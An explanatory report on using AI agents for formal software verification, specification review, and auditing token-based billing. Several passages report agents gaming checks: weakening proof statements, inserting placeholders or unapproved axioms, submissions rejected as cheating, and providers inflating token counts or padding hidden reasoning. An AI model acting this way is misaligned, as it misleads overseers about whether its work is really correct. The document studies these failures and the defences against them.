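Suppose an agent writes a program that moves through the list from left to right and slides each item back to its correct place among the earlier ones. Testing can cover only some lists. To prove the program right for lists of every length, the agent needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a step. A suitable one is that the first k items are in order and the whole list still contains the original items, equally often. The proof then has three parts:

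1. The statement is true at the start, when k is 1, because a single item is always in order and nothing has moved.
2. Each step keeps it true, because the program puts the next item in its correct place and neither adds nor removes anything.
3. When k reaches the length of the list, the statement gives both conditions of the specification.

Suppose the code has a bug and overwrites an item whenever it meets a duplicate. The second part of the proof then fails, because the number of copies has changed. The checker reports the step that failed, and the agent repairs the code and tries again. If the code was right but the proof had a gap, the agent repairs the proof instead. If the specification is wrong, any change to it should go back to the person who approved it.

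Verification tools divide this work in two main ways. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, passes most of the logic to an SMT solver, a program that settles many kinds of logical formula automatically. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that programmers still often have to supply hints such as loop invariants, and that most have never learned the logic behind them. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, the author writes a more explicit proof and a small program called the kernel checks it. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used both approaches and found the solver faster, but if it runs out of time, the person writing the proof has no other way to finish it.

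Few companies write their products in Dafny or Lean. But the tool Aeneas translates programs written in Rust, a widely used language, into Lean so that people can prove properties of ordinary code.

### Why an untrusted model can write the proof

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can quickly check that 89 × 97 is right, no matter who found the numbers or how. Finding a proof may likewise take thousands of failed attempts, but checking it is mechanical.

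An agent can still cheat by changing what it has to prove. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways: weakening the statement, leaving a placeholder that Lean allows for unfinished steps, or adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. The paper's system, EasyProver, prevents this by freezing the statement before the agent starts, rejecting placeholders and allowing only axioms from an approved list. A separate program checks the finished file, so the system doesn't rely on the agent's own report of success.

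People still have to trust several things:

- the specification, which may omit or misstate something important;
- the proof checker, which Kleppmann describes as a small program that is itself verified;
- any axioms that the proof uses;
- the mathematical model of the programming language or processor;
- any tool that translates between the version in the proof and the version that runs, such as a compiler.

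A single false axiom can invalidate a whole set of proofs, because a contradiction makes any statement provable. The Ethereum Foundation therefore documents the four axioms behind a set of Lean proofs about SP1, software that imitates a processor. One is that a particular communication feature is switched off. A reviewer can check these four assumptions far more quickly than the proofs, but must know how the system runs in practice.

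A compiler, which turns source code into instructions for a processor, can introduce errors into a correct program. One solution is to verify the compiler, as the developers of CompCert did for the C language. Another is to prove properties of the compiled program directly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a common family of processors. This removes the need to trust the compiler, and the method works for any programming language. But the proof depends on an accurate model of the processor, and x86 is harder to model than simpler designs such as RISC-V.

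### The Anthropic and Theorem project

Google's OSS-Fuzz project searches for crashes in open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Small test programs feed each library huge numbers of varied inputs. Even billions of inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so finding no crash doesn't prove that the library can't crash.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, turned some of these tests into proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

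EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs for 239 entry points, each of which exercises part of a library. The proofs show that for any input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing to memory it should not touch) or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer wrote into the code). Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

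The guarantee applies to programs that run on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. Most desktop computers and servers use other processors, so the libraries compiled for them would need separate proofs. Code that the entry points never reach could still crash.

The proofs don't show that the libraries work correctly, and Anthropic never claimed they did. An image library that turned every photograph into a black rectangle could pass, unless an assertion checked the picture. The first sorting specification had the same weakness. The narrower property that the proofs do establish is still very useful for security, because attackers often exploit memory errors to take over a computer.

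Claude patched some libraries before it could complete the proofs. Anthropic also published specifications for targets that it could not prove, so 239 counts only the successes and is not enough to calculate a success rate.

The work took a few weeks. If all fifteen people who signed Anthropic's post had worked full-time for four weeks, the total would be a little over one person-year, or about a day and a quarter per entry point. This rough estimate of the human effort leaves out earlier work on tools and models, as well as the computing cost, which could be larger than the cost of the staff.

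Sources disagree on the size of the proofs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a billion lines. Even the smaller figure is about 750,000 lines per entry point. Nobody could review that much text, so the result depends entirely on the checker and the other trusted parts.

### How seL4 compares

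The usual benchmark for how much work verification takes is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* reports that its 8,700 lines of C code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work. That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 2.3 person-years per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a company that wrote 100,000 lines of new code a year would need 230 person-years to verify them.

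CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny. The ratio varies with the program, the property and the tools, so it isn't a reliable guide to the effort of verifying a different program.

Comparing 20 person-years for one kernel with a few weeks for 123 libraries exaggerates the saving. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code does what a detailed specification requires, a much stronger property than not crashing. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) describes how researchers later extended the verification to the compiled program. A fair comparison would require an AI system to verify a new kernel to the same standard.

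A result from mathematics suggests that AI can also handle deep proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate results. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to do the same. Not long before Claude's proof, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had described a coding agent that could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert to manage the project.

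However, everyone agrees on what Fermat's Last Theorem means, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Most software, such as an online shop, has no agreed statement of what it should do. Claude also had a published human proof of the theorem to work from.

Some companies also use verification on commercial software. Slides from Lean (2026) list a verified component in an Amazon privacy service and work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library. The SymCrypt team proves properties of the Rust code as its engineers write it, and adapts the proofs when someone optimises the code for particular hardware. One team member said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This is encouraging, but cryptography suits verification unusually well because mathematical definitions of what the code must compute already exist.

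### Benchmarks for verified code

Recent benchmarks show how well AI systems write proofs when given a specification. Ganguly and colleagues report the results of EasyProver, which used Claude Fable 5 without extra training, on the last three benchmarks in this table. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports the DafnyBench results.

| Benchmark | Task | Result |
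|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Restore missing proof hints in a program | 89% for the best model, 96% for all models together |
| VERINA | Prove or refute statements about programs | 189 of 189 |
| NTP4VC | Prove or refute statements drawn from industrial verification | 597 of 600 |
| AEGIS | Prove statements about Rust programs that an AI wrote | 1,054 of 2,000 |

The older benchmarks are nearly solved, so Ganguly and colleagues created a harder one, AEGIS. An AI agent solved programming puzzles in Rust, and Aeneas translated the solutions into Lean. Another agent wrote statements about them, some deliberately false, and EasyProver had 30 minutes to prove or refute each one. It did not prove 47% of the statements, but it may have refuted some of those, so the share it could not settle may be smaller.

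The new statements are hard to prove partly because they concern real code. Averaging two numbers is simple in mathematics, but a program that adds them first can produce a sum too large for its variable to hold. A proof has to rule this out for every permitted input, even if it never happens in practice.

The programs in AEGIS are still small. Each one is a single function that takes an input and returns an output, and the benchmark excludes some common features, such as hash tables and information kept between calls, both of which a typical business application uses. The hardest proofs needed more than 300 sub-agents in one run, so verifying every routine change this way might be expensive.

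Ma and colleagues studied a task closer to ordinary development. They added formal specifications to 500 real issues from open-source Python projects and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong on some input. When the model received a correct formal specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%.

One issue was a chart that cut off part of its data. The specification required every point to lie inside the chart's boundary. An enormous boundary would meet that condition but be useless, so the specification also required at least one point to touch each side. The sorting example needed a second condition for the same reason.

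The results of Ma and colleagues rest partly on testing. They used axioms to describe the unchanged functions that a fix relied on, and they tested these axioms on many inputs. The proof covered a version of the fix written in a verification language, and they compared their reference versions with the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Those tests could miss a rare difference. Their agent also had access to the known correct fix and the hidden tests while it wrote the specifications. A team working on a new feature has neither, so it would have a harder time getting a correct specification.

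### From ordinary language to a formal specification

Most people describe what they want in ordinary language, and several products for "spec-driven development" now rely on such descriptions. With GitHub's Spec Kit or Amazon's Kiro, a developer writes a structured plan in prose, which the coding agent receives as part of its instructions. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) points out that such plans are often ambiguous and that no machine can check the code against them. A prose plan may still help a reviewer by recording what the developer intended, but someone has to read the code to find out whether the agent followed it. In Ma and colleagues' test, a structured prose specification did not solve the problem of wrong fixes that passed all the tests.

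Expecto, Lee and Heo's system, turns a prose description into a formal specification by working from the top down. In one of their examples, a bomb placed in a grid destroys every wall in its row and column, and a program must decide whether one bomb can destroy all the walls. Expecto first prompts a language model for an outline, which states that if the answer is yes, the chosen position must be inside the grid and the bomb must destroy every wall, and that if the answer is no, no position may work. Expecto then defines "inside the grid" and "destroys every wall" separately.

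After each step, a solver checks the unfinished specification against any examples the user has given. Suppose the model numbers the rows from 0 but the example numbers them from 1. The solver finds that the specification rejects a correct answer, and the model tries again before adding anything that depends on the mistake.

Lee and Heo tested Expecto on two sets of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and APPS, and on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. They judged each specification by whether it accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones.

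| Quality of the specification | HumanEval+ | APPS | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones | 103 (63%) | 59 (46%) | 42 (8%) |
| Accepted correct outputs but was too weak | 42 (26%) | 51 (40%) | 401 (80%) |
| Rejected wrong outputs but also some correct ones | 15 (9%) | 11 (9%) | 24 (5%) |
| Failed on both | 4 (2%) | 6 (5%) | 34 (7%) |

Expecto was a clear improvement on an earlier tool, NL2Postcond, whose best results for the first row were 86, 24 and 14. But the standard was fairly lenient. On the exercises, a specification needed to reject only a majority of the wrong outputs, which the researchers made by shuffling correct outputs between inputs. Subtly wrong outputs are probably harder to reject.

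On real Java code, four in five of Expecto's specifications accepted the correct behaviour but failed to catch the known bug. This may be partly because Expecto worked from short code comments, which often don't describe everything a function should do. A weak specification can look reassuring because the correct program meets it and the proof passes.

Lee and Heo used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. Current models would probably score higher, but they have not solved the problem. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own specifications in Ma and colleagues' test, it resolved no more issues than it did without specifications, and only 56% of those it wrote passed an audit. Most of the rejected specifications covered only part of the required behaviour.

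Models do better when the desired property is narrow and standard. Galois' *Escaping Isla Nublar* describes a tool that prompts a model to annotate C functions with rules for how they use memory, tests the annotations and sends failures back to the model. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, annotated 28 of 31 functions on its first attempt. The model had little to guess about the programmer's intentions, since programmers don't want memory errors. The tool tested the annotations but did not prove them.

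### How much review proofs could save

Proofs save the most time when the code changes but its specification doesn't. When an agent rewrites the sorting program to make it faster, a reviewer who has already approved the two sorting conditions only needs to check what the specification doesn't cover, such as whether the new version is faster. The time per output (L in Naito's inequality) falls almost to zero for such changes.

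The team in the earlier example has 40 pull requests a week, each needing an hour of review, and 30 hours of reviewer time. If 15 of the pull requests leave the specification unchanged and come with valid proofs, the load falls from 40 hours to about 25, and the team can keep up. The other 25 add or change behaviour, so someone has to review a new specification for each. If the unfamiliar notation makes each of these reviews take 75 minutes, the load is about 31 hours and the team falls behind again. Nobody seems to have measured how long developers need to review a formal specification properly, and whether the method saves time could depend on it.

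The savings also depend on how much of a product a team can specify. A cryptographic function has an exact definition, but a requirement such as "the page should be easy to use" does not. A company could verify the parts where errors do the most harm, such as payments and access to customer data, and continue to review the rest.

Formal methods can be useful even without a complete proof. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to express a set of Anthropic's developer tools in Lean, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying parts of the Monad blockchain exposed bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed. These are selected successes from companies with an interest in AI or verification, but they suggest that attempting a proof can reveal errors that rereading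 the code would not. Tolmach and Klaus add that finding bugs this way doesn't show that the remaining code is correct.

In the online shop, a specification could require that whenever customer c changes the address of order o,

owner(o) = c

The agent's faulty code would fail this check immediately, even though it passed every test. A reviewer could approve the line in seconds, but someone would first have to realise that the specification needed it.

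## What formal specification leaves for humans to check

A proof can settle whether code meets its specification. People still have to check that the specification is right and that everything else the proof relies on is true. For proofs to replace code review, as some advocates claim they could, these checks would have to take less time than reading the code and let through no more errors.

### Where verified systems have failed

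*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that came with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the data survives if one server fails. The researchers found 16 bugs over more than eight months.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
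| Verification tools | 3 | A build program reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols, the rules by which servers stay consistent | 0 | None |

Most of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment. One server's code assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request. The proof was right about how the server handled a whole request, but the server crashed when the network delivered only part of one. The three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to give reliable proportions. Still, mature unverified systems of the same kind had many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked where the developers applied them.

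Other studies found a similar pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that the problems found in CompCert were in its specification and in trusted but unverified parts, mostly the last step, which prints instructions for the processor. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. A Claude agent ran about 105 million tests on it and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the program through an unverified part that reads archives. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

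People can also disagree about what counts as a fault in verified code. Cryspen, which develops the cryptographic library libcrux, wrote that nobody had found a bug in the library's verified code. In response, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported two bugs in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard, and one in a proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, which is partly about whether code that follows a faulty specification is itself faulty.

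Even the proof checker can be wrong. In July 2026, Lean fixed a bug in its kernel that let a malicious program get any theorem approved, true or false. Openwall (2026) reports that someone had published a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and that both the kernel and an independent checker, Nanoda, accepted it. According to Lean, Nanoda had an unrelated bug that a proof could exploit at the same time.

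The paper on CompCert considers it unlikely that anyone would hit such a bug by accident and not notice. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) also doubts that bugs in verification tools do much harm in practice. These judgments are reassuring about proofs written by people, but an AI agent may try thousands of ways to get a proof accepted. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could implement and verify 43 code repositories. Of the specifications that the best agent failed to prove, about 14% failed because the grading system rejected the attempt as cheating.

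Advocates of verification can reply that the trusted parts are small enough for people to examine closely. In the systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, the parts that contained the bugs typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The researchers' tests for those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The system with the fewest unverified components had no bugs in its connecting code.

### Specifications that require too little

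A specification that requires too little is harder to catch than one that requires something impossible, because the proof still passes and the defect goes unnoticed. An impossible requirement makes the proof fail, so someone looks for the reason.

Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code in IronFleet, one of the three systems, so that it no longer ignored duplicate requests. The altered server still passed verification. If a bank used such a server, a customer's payment could go through twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correct behaviour did not cover duplicates, and they added a comment saying so. A reviewer who assumed the usual definition would have approved the specification and misunderstood what it guaranteed.

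Gaps in a specification can last for years. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes specification bugs in verified C code from Amazon Web Services. Code review had missed them, and so had coverage checks, which record the lines that run during verification. After one report, Amazon audited related libraries and found many similar problems. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) examined 2,005 verification files from 24 open-source projects and found specification errors in ten of the projects.

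A specification can also leave out something that seems too obvious to write down. One repository in *Vero* assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The original program uses a fast but complicated method that is hard to verify. Three of the four AI configurations replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that it always finds the lowest-cost one. With 20 workers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need 77 years. The specification had no speed requirement. A programmer who looked at the code would probably have noticed the problem within minutes.

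Ye and colleagues also had AI agents look for errors in the benchmark itself, after people had reviewed every specification. The agents found 38 faults in nine repositories. Two of the specifications required different answers for the same character, so no program could meet both. For each fault, the agents had to prove either that a specification was impossible to meet or that the original code violated it. This method can't find a specification that is too weak, so the true number may be higher.

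The best way to look for weak specifications is to try to verify faulty code against them. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes making 32 deliberately faulty versions of a program for shared cryptocurrency wallets and checking that the prover rejected each one. Fonseca and colleagues automated this approach with a tool that disables random pieces of code. It could rediscover IronFleet's gap, but it needed an average of between 18 and 8,015 attempts, depending on the function.

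According to *Using Proof Dependencies to Manage Verification Projects* (2026), measuring a specification's strength in this way is too resource-intensive for large projects. It cites a less demanding method by Tomb and Joshi, who trace which parts of a program a Dafny proof depends on. If the proof never uses a piece of code, the specification may not constrain what that code does.

Faulty outputs are easier to make than faulty programs. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a test that starts with an input and its correct output. The specification should accept that output and reject altered versions of it. One of Lahiri's examples is a program that finds the elements two lists, a and b, have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification that required the result r to have no duplicates and to satisfy

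x ∈ r ⇒ x ∈ a and x ∈ b

Expert reviewers had rated this specification as strong. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it gives these results:

| Output | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3], the right answer | Accepts | Accepts |
| [2, 3, 5] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |

The correction replaces ⇒ with ⇔, so that every common element must appear in the result. GPT-4's version rejects only half of the four wrong outputs, so a reviewer who had misread the arrow could tell from the 50% score that something was wrong. But the score depends on which wrong outputs are tested, and if they were all like [2, 3, 5], GPT-4's version would get a perfect score despite being too weak.

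### Systems that nobody can specify

All these tests depend on someone knowing what the right behaviour is. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that for most systems nobody does. Experts know how to specify a compiler, so with enough money they could verify GCC, a widely used one. No amount of money would let them verify a web browser, because nobody can state precisely what a browser should do.

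Galois lists five features of systems that suit specification. The behaviour of such a system has a fairly simple mathematical description, which helps people reason about the system. The system has a clear boundary, its designers and users agree on what it should do, and its specification changes little during development. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels, the best-known successes of verification, have these features.

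The PDF format has proved difficult to specify formally, even though it has a published standard. Users tend to blame the reader program if a document doesn't open, so each program repairs faulty documents in its own way. Galois could not say whether most of the documents in a large collection of PDFs were good or bad. After several years of work, Galois's specification didn't match what real programs do or settle what they should do. By contrast, Lahiri reports that an AI system called 3DGen produced verified parsers for 20 standard network formats.

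A user interface is even harder to specify. For the online shop's address page, a developer could specify that the "save" button stays visible on every screen size and that customers can reach every field from the keyboard. A page could meet both conditions and still confuse customers about which order they are changing. The developer could require that nine in ten customers complete the task, but only a trial with customers can show whether they do.

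Galois's view that specifiable systems are a "tiny" niche is an estimate based on experience with clients, not a count of systems. Galois also accepts that most systems follow some formal specification in their core functions, so a good reply to the objection is to specify only the properties that matter most. For example, a developer can require, without a complete theory of online shopping, that only the customer who placed an order can change its address.

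Developers can check such a property without a proof. In property-based testing, they write a general rule, and a tool tries it on thousands of random inputs. For the shop, the tool could create 100 customers and some orders, have a random customer try to change the address on a random order, and check that the address changes only if the order belongs to that customer. About 99% of these attempts would involve the wrong customer, so the parcel fault would almost certainly appear within the first few. Testing would probably miss a fault that occurs for only one input in a trillion, whereas a proof would cover it.

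A weak property is as much of a problem in property-based testing as a weak specification is in a proof. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* recommends this kind of testing and uses a sorting function as its example. The example test checks only that the output is in order, so it has the same gap as the first sorting specification.

### Reviewing a specification that a model wrote

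According to the Imperial College article, a specification for a messy real application is often harder to write than the application itself, and can be longer. Developers may therefore want a language model to write the specification. A person must then review it, or the model will have decided both what the program should do and how to do it.

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used models to write specifications and programs in Lean for 3,037 programming exercises. The results had to pass tests and several AI judges. One of the researchers then reviewed 300 of them without AI help. This review and later attempts to prove the programs correct found errors in 22 of the 300 (about 7%), some in the specification and others in the program.

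The researchers had also written each specification in two forms, one mathematical and one that a computer could run, and tried to prove that the two agreed. They eventually found 14 specification errors in the 300 exercises. In nine of these, the proof had succeeded because both forms contained the same misunderstanding, and only the human reviewer noticed.

The reviewer found 12 of the 14 errors, a much higher detection rate than in most experiments on code review. But this was one careful specialist with short exercises, and nobody knows how many errors remain. One of the two that got past the reviewer was a matter of brackets. The specification was supposed to mean

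for every i, if i < n, then (A ⇔ B)

The brackets were missing from the text, and Lean interpreted it as

for every i, (if i < n, then A) ⇔ B

The second version looks right to a person, but it rejects every possible output. Attempting a proof exposed the error. People and proof tools therefore catch different mistakes, and using both is safer than using either alone.

Wang and colleagues later trained their own models for the task and had experts review 100 specifications that had passed the automatic checks. Ten were wrong, all because they omitted a limit on the permitted inputs. These errors are fairly harmless because requiring a program to work on more inputs than necessary makes a proof harder but doesn't let a faulty program pass. Ma and colleagues' audit showed that models do worse on real software.

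Specification mistakes are more dangerous when the model has already seen faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) has a separate category for specifications that describe what the faulty code does instead of what the user asked for. In the online shop, an agent might read its own code and specify that any logged-in customer can change any address, and the proof would still pass.

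Asking a model to criticise a specification can make it worse. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Wooldridge, Yu and Bernardini, 2026) found that such criticism spoiled 11.8% of correct specifications. When mechanical checks were used to find errors instead, the figure fell to 1.3%.

How much a person has to read varies widely. One of the main theorems about lean-zip, that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original, takes four lines. It is easy to read, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, so a reviewer needs further theorems to know that the program uses the right format. In *Vero*, the average repository had 63 specifications for 17 functions. Working out what 63 formulas jointly allow could take longer than reading 17 short functions.

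One approach is to show people examples instead of formulas. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could mean returning [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it.

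That is a large gain for a few simple questions, though the study was small and used short benchmark problems. TiCoder also depends on the candidates behaving differently. If every candidate for the shop's address page omitted the ownership check, nothing would trigger a question about who owns the order.

### A legal brief

Most of what language models write is ordinary text, and no specification can define a correct essay, diagnosis or business plan. Legal briefs are a useful test because a machine can easily check some of their contents. Suppose a tenant's lawyer argues that a landlord must return a deposit and cites an earlier case in which a court ordered this.

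| Question about the cited case | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A program that searches a legal database |
| Does the quoted sentence appear in it? | A program that compares the text |
| Has a later court overturned it? | A program can find later rulings, but a lawyer may have to judge what they changed |
| Is the case relevant to this tenant? | A lawyer |
| Is the argument sound? | A lawyer, and the judge may disagree |

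Perhaps the landlord in the earlier case never inspected the flat, while this one did. The two sides may be disputing whether that difference matters, so there is no agreed answer to put into a specification.

A lawyer could translate an argument into logic and have a solver check that the conclusion follows from the premises. But lawyers often argue over the premises, for example whether an email late on a Friday counts as "reasonable notice". The translation could also be wrong. In Wooldridge and colleagues' experiments, many translations were wrong even though the solver ran without errors.

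Checking the mechanical parts automatically is still worthwhile, because it costs very little and would stop the invented citations that courts have fined lawyers for. But it saves only a little review time. If a brief cites 30 cases, and a lawyer needs two minutes to look up each one and 20 minutes to judge its relevance, automatic lookup reduces the work from 11 hours to 10. A program could save more time by linking each claim to the passage meant to support it, but a lawyer who read only that passage might miss an exception on the next page.

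### When review effort falls

Specification saves the most time when a short and stable specification covers a lot of code that changes often. Let S be the time needed to review the first specification, and suppose that the code changes n times a year and the specification k times. If each change to the specification takes u hours to review, and each code change still needs e hours for matters that the specification leaves out, the total is

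S + k × u + n × e

Suppose a component changes 50 times a year and reviewing each change by reading the code takes an hour. With a formal specification, reviewers would instead spend 10 hours on the initial specification, 75 minutes on each later change to it, and 10 minutes on the remaining check for each code change.

| Hours of review in the first year | Specification changes twice | Specification changes 40 times |
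|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 10 | 10 |
| Changes to the specification | 2.5 | 50 |
| Matters the specification leaves out | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Total | 20.8 | 68.3 |
| Reading the code instead | 50 | 50 |

With these invented figures, specification saves time if no more than 25 of the 50 code changes also alter the specification. Testing the specification against faulty programs and reviewing the unverified connections would add to the total time. A team might accept a higher total to make a payment system safer, but this would not reduce its reviewers' workload.

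The first review of a specification can serve every program that shares it. Galois gives the example of Rust, whose compiler checks a standard set of rules that prevent memory errors in every program that keeps to the language's safe features, so nobody has to write or review those rules again for each new program. The proofs for 123 open-source libraries likewise reused one general requirement, that the program must not crash. But a mistake in a shared specification affects everyone who relies on it, so a shared specification deserves more careful review than one for a single program.

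Properties that many programs share, such as memory safety, tend to cover little of what a particular business wants. In the online shop, the rule about who can change an address may stay the same for years while designers alter the page every week. A proof that the code follows this rule would spare reviewers from rechecking it after each change, but someone would still have to look at the page.

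## Token pricing and the length of output

People still have to read whatever a proof doesn't cover, and longer output takes longer to read. Many providers charge by the token, the unit of text (often a word or part of a word) that a model processes. Three times as many tokens therefore cost three times as much, which naturally raises the suspicion that providers make answers long on purpose.

That suspicion combines three claims that need different evidence. A provider could overstate the number of tokens in an answer, which an independent count might reveal. It could count honestly and still earn more from longer answers, depending on its prices, its costs and how customers respond. Or it could deliberately make its models wordy to raise bills, but showing this would require evidence of how and why it trained or instructed them, not just evidence that it had an incentive.

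### One answer, four tokens or seven

The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked where a conference is located and uses four tokens to answer "Tangier, Morocco". The provider could claim that the model used seven, and the customer would see the same two words but pay 75% more.

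Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, analyse this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another for work it can't fully observe. In simplified notation, the provider's profit from an answer is

U = r × m − c × n − k

Here n is the number of tokens the model generated, m is the number the provider reports, r is the price per token and c is the cost of generating one. The last term, k, is the cost of any computing the provider uses to make a false report look plausible. An honest provider reports m = n and has no such cost.

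Suppose a provider charges $40 per million tokens and spends $20 generating them. If it reports the count honestly, it makes a profit of $20 on a million tokens. If it reports them as 1.75 million, its revenue rises to $70 while its cost stays at $20, so its profit rises to $50.

Competition on advertised prices could increase the temptation to overreport tokens. A dishonest newcomer could charge 20% less per token than an honest rival, report 25% more tokens and earn the same amount per answer. It would also attract customers who look only at the advertised price.

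Providers could make cheating harder by publishing the probability that the model gave each token, since an odd way of dividing a word is usually improbable. Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one. In tests with a small Llama model, a simple method overcharged customers by up to 11.2% under a loose standard of plausibility and 0.28% under the strictest standard tested. The method worked only with settings that made the model's choice of words unusually random.

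### Charging by the character

Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead. They prove that a price that sums a charge for each token removes the provider's gain from misreporting only if it depends on the characters alone. "Tangier, Morocco" has 16 characters, including the comma and the space, however the provider divides it into tokens.

A provider would convert its price per token to a price per character by multiplying it by the average number of tokens per character. If a token averages four characters, $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. The answer then costs $0.00016, the same as four tokens billed honestly.

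The provider's costs still depend on the number of tokens, so it would earn less on text that splits into many short tokens, as text in languages other than English often does. In a test with a Llama model and an assumed profit margin of 20%, Velasco and colleagues found that 92.4% of answers would remain profitable. The change would also reward companies for developing models that fit more text into each token.

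A provider paid by the character still earns more from a 900-word answer than from a 300-word one. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier. Customers also can't check a character count for text that the provider doesn't show them.

### Checking the bill

In their paper on auditing, Velasco and colleagues describe how an outside auditor could detect false token counts. The auditor sends the provider a series of questions and uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally need for each answer. A running score starts at 1, and after each answer the auditor multiplies it by

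1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens)

where λ controls how quickly the score responds. If the provider is honest, the differences average out to zero. The auditor flags the provider once the score passes 20, a threshold that keeps the chance of ever flagging an honest provider to at most 5%.

With λ = 0.07, the value for one of the models, two extra tokens multiply the score by 1.14. Without random variation, the score of a provider that added two tokens to every answer would exceed the threshold after 23 answers. In simulations, the audit caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest one.

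The auditor needs the model's probabilities, and the developer of a proprietary model might share them only if a regulator required it. The audit also compares different ways of dividing the same text into tokens, so a provider that makes the text itself longer would pass.

Hidden reasoning is harder to audit. Many models reason before they answer, and customers pay for that reasoning even when they can't read it. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which showed users only a summary. An auditor who relies on the provider's own evidence can be misled, so Hoque and colleagues call for evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as results from a third party that runs the request again.

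A charge might be unfair even if the token count is correct. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could add an instruction that makes the model reason longer than the question needs. The customer would then pay for many tokens that the model did generate but that were of no use to the customer.

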